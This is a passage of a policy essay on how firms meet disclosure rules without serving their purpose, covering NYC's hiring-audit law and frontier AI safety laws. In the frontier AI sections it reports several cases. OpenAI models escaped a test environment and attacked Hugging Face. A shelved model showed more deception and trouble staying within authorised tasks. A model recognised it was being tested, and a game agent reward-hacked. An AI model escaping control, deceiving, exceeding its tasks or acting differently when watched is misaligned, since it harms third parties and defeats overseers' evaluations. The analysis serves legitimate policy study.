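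A missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the definition doesn't cover its tool. It may be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable audit. The students may also have overlooked a document, and they wouldn't have seen a notice that an employer lawfully sent by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

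The share of covered employers that published an audit is unknown. It was about 5% if all 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered software, and 100% if only the 14 that published an audit used it. Surveys suggest that hiring software is common, but they don't show how much weight employers give it, and whether the law applies depends on that weight.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

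The sample mostly represents graduate jobs, and the search took place only about four months after enforcement began. Publication has increased since. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 public bias audits up to November 2024, though some may be yearly renewals. The higher count doesn't show how many employers should have published audits.

### The audits nobody published

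The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The software may have been fair, or pooled data and comparisons at the median may have made it look fairer than it was.

Interviews with auditors suggest another explanation, which is that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools, and possibly most, have impact ratios below four-fifths. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The auditors' estimate may be too high, because their services are worth more if bias is common, but they have less to gain from saying that clients declined to publish. At least one employer had taken its audit down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below four-fifths for two groups. The employer may have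 removed the audit because it stopped using the software.

For an employer with a bad audit, the cost of disclosing (S in the earlier cost model) includes the risk that the EEOC or a rejected applicant uses the published number in a lawsuit. The penalty for ignoring the law is at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the chance of the city imposing that maximum is 1%, the expected cost is under $6,000. A lawyer who compares this with the lawsuit risk might reasonably advise against publishing, even though that breaks the law. An employer that can describe its software as outside the law's definition may not have to make this choice.

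This also makes the published audits a poor guide for job seekers. Employers with bad results have reasons not to publish them, so a candidate who avoids an employer that reports an impact ratio of 0.75 may apply to another whose software is worse.

### The Comptroller's review

DCWP's then commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency did not specialize in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor had given it no new resources for the job. She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints.

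In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. DCWP had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time, Hoodline (2026) reports. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

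Better call handling would help only so much, because DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. Applicants whose employer never sent a notice have the strongest grounds for complaint, but they have no way of knowing that a tool was used.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and an agreement to get technical help from another city office, but it had not used either properly.

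It had found the 32 companies in Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. The scrutiny therefore fell mostly on companies that had published something rather than on those that had published nothing.

In its reply, DCWP said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is true but weak, because the law makes such evidence very hard to find. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask some employers to demonstrate their software. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Without such a process, most employers that wrongly consider themselves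 exempt still face little risk of enforcement.

### A more aggressive agency

That policy may change under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. His best-known initiatives so far concern prices and subscriptions, and there doesn't appear to have been a prominent case under Local Law 144.

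The City Council has not rewritten the definition of a covered tool. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees. A separate bill, which Hoodline covered in May, would create a city office for AI with an online complaint portal. The portal would fix the problem of misdirected calls, but applicants would still lack information. Staff who can demand a company's hiring procedures and watch recruiters use the software would help more, since they could test an employer's claim that the score is just one factor.

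### What the law has achieved

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that somebody had to require bias audits of hiring software before there was agreement on what they should contain, and the city at least made companies publish them. There is fairly good evidence that this created an audit practice. Firms now sell these audits, there is a standard set of calculations, and researchers have well over a hundred published examples to criticise. However, the state's auditors found problems that call the quality of the practice into question.

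The claim that vendors improved their software has much less support. A vendor whose customers must publish impact ratios has a reason to raise them, but the published ratios don't show what a tool's results were before the law, and employers can withhold the bad ones. The evidence that employers changed their behavior is better. One employer in the Cornell study avoided these tools, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others have too, even without enforcement. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need the software.

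It is hard to say whether candidates benefit when an employer goes back to human recruiters. People discriminate too, and no law makes an employer publish impact ratios for its recruiters. An employer could replace a tool that has a ratio of 0.85 with a hiring manager whose ratio would be 0.7 without anyone finding out.

### Other ways to write the law

Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. They would also put all audits in one public collection, and they suggest that a law could set a minimum impact ratio. The broader definition would cost employers more and cover some software that hardly affects hiring decisions, but an inspector could apply it by checking whether the software shows a score or ranking. A minimum ratio is riskier because, as long as employers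 can choose which period or region to include and can pool their data, some would pick whatever data clears the minimum.

Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only detailed notices, not audits, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer accused of discrimination can point to its own bias testing, which gives it a reason to test even though it doesn't have to publish the results. The notice requirement still depends on whether the software's output was a "substantial factor" in the decision.

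Illinois regulates the result more directly. Since January 2026 an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whether or not it has done an audit. It must also tell employees that it uses AI, but in June the state postponed its detailed rules on those notices. The ban on discriminatory effects is much harder to satisfy in form alone, though somebody still has to discover and prove the discrimination.

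Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, covered more software and imposed more duties. It applied to software that helps to make an important decision and could change the outcome, so the insurer in the earlier example could not have avoided the law by giving the score equal weight. It placed duties on developers as well as employers. Most employers had to assess the risk of discrimination every year and offer rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to appeal, but they did not have to hire an independent auditor. Legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Under the 2024 text, employers that carried out these duties were also presumed to have taken reasonable care, so even an employer that did not intend to act on the yearly assessment would have had a reason to complete it.

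## Frontier AI: compute thresholds, published safety frameworks and tests

AI developers, like New York City's employers, have a lot of say in how a disclosure law applies to them. California requires the largest ones to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write it themselves. They also run most of the tests on their own models, and usually keep secret the figures that would show whether the law covers a model.

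These laws are too new to have the before-and-after data that exist for sesame or car emissions. Good evidence shows that a developer has tuned a model to a public ranking, and that one legal threshold no longer identifies the most capable models. There is much less evidence that anyone has gamed a safety law.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

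A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition instead. Illinois has passed a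 similar law.

The EU's AI Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the European market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance, so the code works partly like a safe harbour. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

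The fourth law, California's AB 2013, covers only training data. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a developer must post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system that was released in 2022 or later and that it offers to Californians.

| Law | Purpose | Proxy | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fewer catastrophes, through more transparency | Framework, model reports and incident reports | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
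| RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same | Much the same documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Informed customers and copyright owners | Technical documents and training-data summary | The European Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Fewer large-scale harms | Evaluations, risk documents and incident reports | AI Office |
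| AB 2013 | Informed users and copyright owners | A statement on a website | No dedicated agency |

The European duties and AB 2013 apply to each model or system. SB 53 applies some duties to developers and others to models, and RAISE does the same. Training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer, but it must report only on models that are themselves above that threshold. A company could therefore have a legally binding framework and still release a strong model, trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold, without the report that SB 53 requires for models above it.

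The purpose of SB 53 is also somewhat unclear. In the findings at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature declares an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy. If transparency is the whole purpose, a clear and honest framework achieves it even when the safeguards it describes are poor, but that framework is only a proxy if the purpose is to reduce the number of catastrophes.

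### Two theories of how rules miss their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the Institute for Law and AI, borrows its central idea from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable proxy for winning. The program learned to score more by circling through the same bonuses, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. The paper argues that laws fail in a similar way when they rely on a proxy that doesn't produce the result lawmakers wanted. A rule is underinclusive if it misses conduct it should catch, and overinclusive if it catches conduct it should leave alone.

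*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with regulating AI. The first is regulatory mismatch, which occurs when a rule's objective doesn't reflect the value people care about, or when what companies do in response doesn't achieve that objective. For example, limiting large open models to prevent bioweapons achieves little if people can get the same help from a smaller model or from Wikipedia. The second is value conflict. Checking software for bias, for instance, requires data on race and sex, which privacy rules discourage companies from collecting.

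The theories overlap, but they imply different repairs. A better proxy can fix a misspecified rule but cannot remove a conflict between two things that people want. Compute thresholds have both problems. The number of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, and outsiders cannot verify it without information that developers consider a trade secret.

### The models below the line

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as

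C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in training. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under California's line. If the developer then spends 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.12 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 applies.

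Legislators chose compute because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and because bigger runs have tended to produce more capable models. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train now could be matched with 3.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.2 × 10²⁵ the year after. The law would cover the first model but not the two later ones, though all three would be equally capable.

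Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 still requires Anthropic to have a safety framework, but it doesn't require a report for most of the company's recent models.

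*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicted this kind of failure from an older case. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. The government raised the limit repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 it was 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, but this type of limit stayed in force until 2006.

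The paper predicts that compute thresholds for AI will fail in two ways at once: a growing number of dangerous models will fall below them as training methods improve, and cheaper computing will let more ordinary companies cross them. California's $500 million revenue test reduces the second problem, since a company with less revenue doesn't have to write a framework even if it crosses the threshold.

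### Drift without gaming

A proxy can lose its value because the world changes or because somebody exploits it. The supercomputer limit lost its value mainly for the first reason, while American limits on exporting AI chips to China are a clear case of the second. After the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company modified them to fall within the rules and sold the new versions in China. A year later the department restricted those too. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line", she would control it "the very next day".

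If developers were gaming the 10²⁶ threshold, their training runs should cluster just below it. Outsiders cannot check for this because developers rarely publish their compute. Anthropic's disclosure that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations suggests it was not gaming the threshold, since a company trying to avoid the law would have no reason to stop so far short. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

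That evidence covers one company, which chose what to disclose. But the incentive to game the threshold is also weak. A report costs little compared with a large training run, and a developer that cut its training short to avoid writing one would risk a worse product. The threshold has drifted, but there is no public evidence that anyone has gamed it. That could change if legislators attach a heavier requirement to the threshold, such as a licence or a mandatory delay.

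If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. The EU's arrangement is more flexible, because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can designate a model that used less compute as a systemic risk. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

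OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but points out that the measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A binding limit on loss would therefore give developers a reason to shift effort to that later stage. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. These are closer to the purpose of the thresholds than compute is, but harder to measure.

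### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

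Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the compute threshold. The law's definition of an incident is another obstacle, because it counts loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is physically injured. An attack on a company's servers would usually fall outside that category, even if the model had taken 10²⁷ operations to train. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only under further conditions, including a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

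In Europe the answer is less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but that similar ones in future might not have to be reported. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) questions whether the rules cover the model that OpenAI blamed. The Act regulates models that a company has placed on the market, so it is unclear how it applies to experiments on unreleased ones. But the code of practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even when nobody is hurt.

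OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, although the gap in California's law allowed it to stay silent. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called the police. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. More worryingly, staff saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to OpenAI's own account. A rule that requires reports only after injuries gives regulators no access to such warnings.

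Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have kept his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The incident supports the claim that the definition covers too little, but it doesn't show that the stricter bill would have prevented the attack.

### What developers disclose about their data

AB 2013 requires a developer's statement to cover 12 subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and how many data points they hold. But developers need only provide a "high-level summary" and can give the number of data points as a general range.

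The descriptions that developers already published with their models in 2025 show how little a high-level summary can contain:

| Model | Sources that the developer named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Public internet data; data from partners; material from users, human trainers and researchers |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Public internet data up to March 2025; non-public data from third parties; material from contractors and from users who agreed; synthetic data |
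| xAI's Grok 4 | Public internet data; data that third parties produced for xAI; data from users or contractors; internally generated data |

Anthropic's description is slightly more specific, because it gives a cut-off date and mentions that users had agreed. None of the three names a dataset or gives an amount. A novelist couldn't learn from any of them whether a company trained on her books. Developers wrote these descriptions before AB 2013 applied, so they aren't evidence of how anyone complies with it. But a statement in the same style could address several of the 12 subjects without telling the novelist any more.

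The EU's template for training-data summaries is stricter about sources. A large company must name the large public datasets it used and list the top tenth of the internet domains it took text from, ranked by volume. A newspaper can look for its own address in that list. The template is much looser about quantity, because its highest band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which probably puts every leading model in the same category. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

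xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own datasets were unusual in content, size or preparation.

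The lawsuit illustrates Guha and colleagues' value conflict. The details that would help a copyright owner most, such as which archives a company bought and how it filtered them, are also the most useful to a competitor. If a court protects these details as secrets, companies will probably write vaguer statements. Vague statements are therefore a likely form of compliance under AB 2013, but it is too early to tell whether they will become the norm, since no agency reviews the statements and no court has decided how much detail is enough.

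### Does the law reward a vague framework?

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as guidelines in which a company specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and ties test results to release decisions. SB 53 later required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

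Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises. Suppose two companies release equally risky models after one outside laboratory has tested each. Company A's framework promises tests by two outside laboratories, while Company B's promises "external testing where appropriate". Only A has broken the law, although both did the same testing. A cautious lawyer at A would suggest B's wording for the next edition, and SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

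How strong the temptation is depends on what a breach costs. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies it covers. RAISE has the same cap, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Bad publicity or an angry customer could easily cost a company more than the fine. Some pressures also favour detail. SB 53 prescribes the topics that a framework must address, so a company can't leave out cybersecurity or outside testing, and signatories to the EU code commit to more.

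Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It may have separated them only for convenience, since the voluntary policy changes often and covers more than the law does. But the separation also means that breaking a promise in the voluntary policy doesn't automatically violate SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from that policy a pledge to halt training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It attributed the change mainly to competition and the lack of government action, so the removal isn't good evidence that SB 53 led companies to weaken their voluntary commitments.

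xAI's 2025 framework shows that a precise promise can still be undemanding. For dishonesty, it committed the company to release models only if they lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. An inspector could check that promise in an afternoon. A model that lied in 45% of the cases would pass.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated AI companies' risk management in 2025, and the highest score was Anthropic's 35%. These ratings predate the law, so they can't show that it made the frameworks vague. A fair test would compare each company's framework before and after the law took effect in January 2026, and count the promises in each version that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

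In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests suggested the model couldn't. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and intended to clarify it. California doesn't appear to have taken public action.

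The ambiguity helped OpenAI's defence, whether or not the drafters intended it, so an unclear framework can be legally useful. This doesn't show that companies are making their frameworks vaguer for that reason, which remains a prediction. Singer and colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. A state could remove much of the advantage of vagueness by specifying a minimum, such as a named threshold and a named consequence for each risk.

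### When a test stops measuring

These laws require developers to test their models and to publish or submit the results, but none sets a pass mark for a model, so a misleading test can still produce a reassuring document.

A test can stop distinguishing good models from better ones without anyone cheating, because scores get close to the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, came out in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. By 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was little room left to improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the natural life cycle of a benchmark.

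Contamination is worse, because it makes the score itself misleading. Developers collect training data from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model can learn the answers during training. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

Developers sometimes also tune models deliberately. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which users pick the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. LMArena changed its policy and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later ranked about 32nd. Meta was competing for attention and had no safety rule to satisfy, but the case shows that a developer can prepare a special model for a known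 test, much as carmakers prepared cars for laboratory tests.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, without any instruction from the developer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, the outside tester Apollo Research found that the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo didn't think its results could support a conclusion about the model's alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, which weakens the evidence from safety evaluations even if the company is honest.

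### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by Urs Gasser and co-authors, argues that AI tests aren't independent of what they measure, because developers use the results to guide training, so a better benchmark soon becomes another target. The paper also points out that, while Volkswagen cheated deliberately, an AI model may learn to perform for an evaluation without anyone intending it.

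They therefore want regulators to supervise the tests as well as the models. Their proposal has several parts:

- Institutions should regularly ask whether a measure still tracks what they care about, and involve the people whom the system affects.
- Regulators should use several measures that constrain each other, because a single score can hide a loss of safety behind a gain in accuracy.
- Every major evaluation should expire unless somebody shows that it still works.
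- Regulators should study how tests fail. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use.

The essay cites a March 2026 report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before release. This is probably the essay's most practical point, as Europe's experience with fuel meters in plug-in hybrids suggests.

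The paper overstates how models adapt when it says that they absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. A model's parameters don't change during an ordinary test. The results influence a later model only if the developer trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. A regulator can interrupt that process by keeping its questions private, replacing them often and giving the developer only a general result. Such tests will still lose value eventually, but a test that works for two years is much more useful than one that works for two months.

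Another reply is that a required procedure can become a proxy as easily as a score can. A company can hold the review meeting, invite the affected groups, write the minutes and change nothing. With a score, an outsider can at least see that one model did worse than another. Giving tests expiry dates also makes results from different years harder to compare, and a developer could blame a bad result on an untried test.

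AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) views the existing laws more favourably, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator that wants to learn how tests decay needs developers to publish their results first. They differ on how much confidence to place in those results. Guha and colleagues also worry about who would do the checking, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government in 2022.

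### A shelved model and the outside auditors

Internal tests do sometimes change what a company does. In September 2026, despite a very competitive market, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

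It is less clear whether the law influenced the decision. OpenAI had its own framework before SB 53, and the decision came two months after the Hugging Face incident, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. The disclosure duty may have added to the pressure, because a company that released the model would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessment or risk making a misleading statement. In the earlier cost model, a bad test result raises S, the cost of disclosing, which can make fixing the model the lower-cost option. But a developer that retrains a model after a failed test may fix only its behaviour on that test.

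Outside auditors could help to tell whether a firm is serving the purpose of the rules or only satisfying them. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors will start work before it is settled what they should check against.

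Access will matter at least as much as standards. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unusually close look at how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to describe which of its findings depended on that material.

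Readers of such an audit have to trust the auditor's judgement, but they can see where evidence is missing. That is much better than an audit whose client can withhold a bad result, as some New York employers apparently did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations and giving them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. It should become clear in 2027 whether the six companies' auditors get similar access and may publish what they find.

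## What decides whether a firm fixes the problem or only satisfies the rule

In most of the seven cases, the cheapest lawful response did little for the rule's purpose, yet some firms fixed the problem anyway.

| Rule | Purpose | Proxy | Cheapest lawful response | Who checks | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame labelling | Fewer allergic reactions | Sesame named on the label | Add sesame and declare it | FDA | 240 products gained sesame, 182 lost it |
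| Proposition 65 | Less exposure to harmful chemicals | A warning | Warn about everything | Mostly private enforcers | 25 of 32 business leaders reported reformulation |
| COPPA | Parents' control over children's data | Consent for users known to be under 13 | Ask for a birth date and look no further | FTC and states | 55% of 12-year-olds on Facebook in 2011 |
| British and Australian age checks | Less harm to children online | An age check | Use the weakest check the regulator accepts | Ofcom, eSafety | Britain: 73% of children recalled harmful content, up from 70%. Australia: 42% of under-16s had accounts, down from 52% |
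| Car CO2 targets | Lower emissions | Laboratory result | Prepare the car for the test | Approval authorities | Gap between road and laboratory grew from 7% to 37% |
| New York's Local Law 144 | Less discrimination in hiring | Published bias audit | Keep the software outside the definition | DCWP, mostly after complaints | Audits from 18 of 391 employers |
| Frontier AI laws | Fewer catastrophes | Safety framework and reports | Promise little that an outsider could check | State agencies, EU AI Office | None yet |

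Much of the last column counts products, accounts or documents, which are proxies too.

### Six kinds of response

Most of the lawful shortcuts belong to one of six types:

- **Adding the disclosed thing.** Bakers put sesame in the dough so that they could declare it.
- **Over-warning.** Californian businesses put cancer warnings on goods they had never tested.
- **Avoiding knowledge.** A website asks for a birth date, believes the answer and ignores signs that the user is a child.
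- **Self-exclusion from scope.** An employer gives its hiring software just too little weight for the audit law to apply.
- **Substitution.** Manufacturers replaced BPA with BPS, a similar chemical that California had not yet listed.
- **Tuning to the test.** Carmakers charged the battery and picked a smooth track before measuring emissions.

California's law produced three of these responses. Some businesses warn about everything, which also lets them avoid finding out what their products contain, and others switched chemicals. A general-audience website that bans under-13s and then doesn't look for them combines self-exclusion with avoiding knowledge. In New York, an employer that can't escape the definition may still be able to improve its published ratio by pooling its data with other companies'. There are also examples of tuning (Meta's special model for a public ranking) and substitution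 (Nvidia's redesigned chips) in the AI industry, though neither involved a safety law.

A vague safety framework fits none of the types, because a company that writes its own promises doesn't need to evade them. Displacement isn't one of the types either, because the users move rather than the company.

### Why "cancer" and "sesame" had different effects

The earlier cost model compares F, the cost of fixing the problem, with D + S, the direct cost of disclosing plus the profit lost by disclosing, and with pL, the expected penalty for ignoring the rule. It explains the contrast between California's warnings and sesame labels fairly well. A cancer warning on a shampoo bottle could put off any customer, so S is large, and many big companies paid F. A sesame label on a loaf puts off only the few consumers who are allergic, and perhaps their families, so S is small.

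The cost of fixing the problem also matters. Sesame is cheap to remove from foods other than bread, and companies removed it from more of these products than they added it to, even though declaring it would have lost them few customers.

This simple version doesn't fit carmakers. A high CO2 figure was expensive for them, but much of the improvement they reported appeared only in laboratory tests. They had a fourth option, which was to lower the figure without changing the car much. If E is the cost of the cheapest way to improve a figure without fixing the problem, a firm that cares only about money fixes the problem only if F is lower than each of D + S, pL and E.

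In the earlier floor cleaner example, where many buyers were put off by the warning, the company's cheapest choice was to remove the solvent for $400,000 a year. Suppose a supplier now offers an unlisted solvent from the same chemical family for $150,000. The company switches and the warning disappears, but customers may be no safer.

This suggests that if S is small, firms will disclose and carry on, by adding the allergen or warning about everything. If S is large, they will look for a way around the rule, and fix the problem when they can't find a cheap one. A more frightening label therefore helps only if the ways around the rule are expensive. The New York employers fit this pattern, since a bad audit could lead to a lawsuit and the definition of covered software gave them a way around the rule.

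### Where the explanation fits badly

Some food manufacturers dedicated buildings or equipment to sesame-free production when they could have added a little sesame flour instead. They may sell to schools or to families with allergies, in which case S was large for them. Or their managers may have thought that adding an allergen was wrong, which the model doesn't account for.

Some companies that Jennifer Ohayon interviewed about Proposition 65 did more than the law required, partly because they couldn't tell what the threshold meant for their product. So how hard it is to work out what a rule requires can also affect whether a firm fixes the problem or only satisfies the rule.

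British pornography sites also seem to comply more than the risk of enforcement would predict. All ten of the most popular sites had age checks, even though the checks drove visitors away and Ofcom had investigated only a tiny share of sites. This is probably because p, the chance of enforcement, varies enormously between sites, and a famous site can expect a regulator's attention. The average rate of enforcement is therefore a poor guide to what any particular firm expects.

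A more serious weakness is that hardly anyone has measured S. Without measurements, it is easy to argue in a circle, concluding that a company reformulated because S was large and then citing the reformulation as proof that S was large. Two disclosure rules from outside the seven cases provide a fairer test, and for restaurant grades there is an estimate of what a bad result costs.

### Trans-fat labels

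Trans fats raise the risk of heart disease. Most of the trans fat in modern diets came from partially hydrogenated oils, which are vegetable oils hardened for baking and frying. Since 2006, American companies have had to print the grams of trans fat per serving on packaged food, but they can print "0 g" for anything under 0.5 g. The model predicts that if shoppers avoid products that list trans fat, companies will reduce it to below 0.5 g per serving and then stop.

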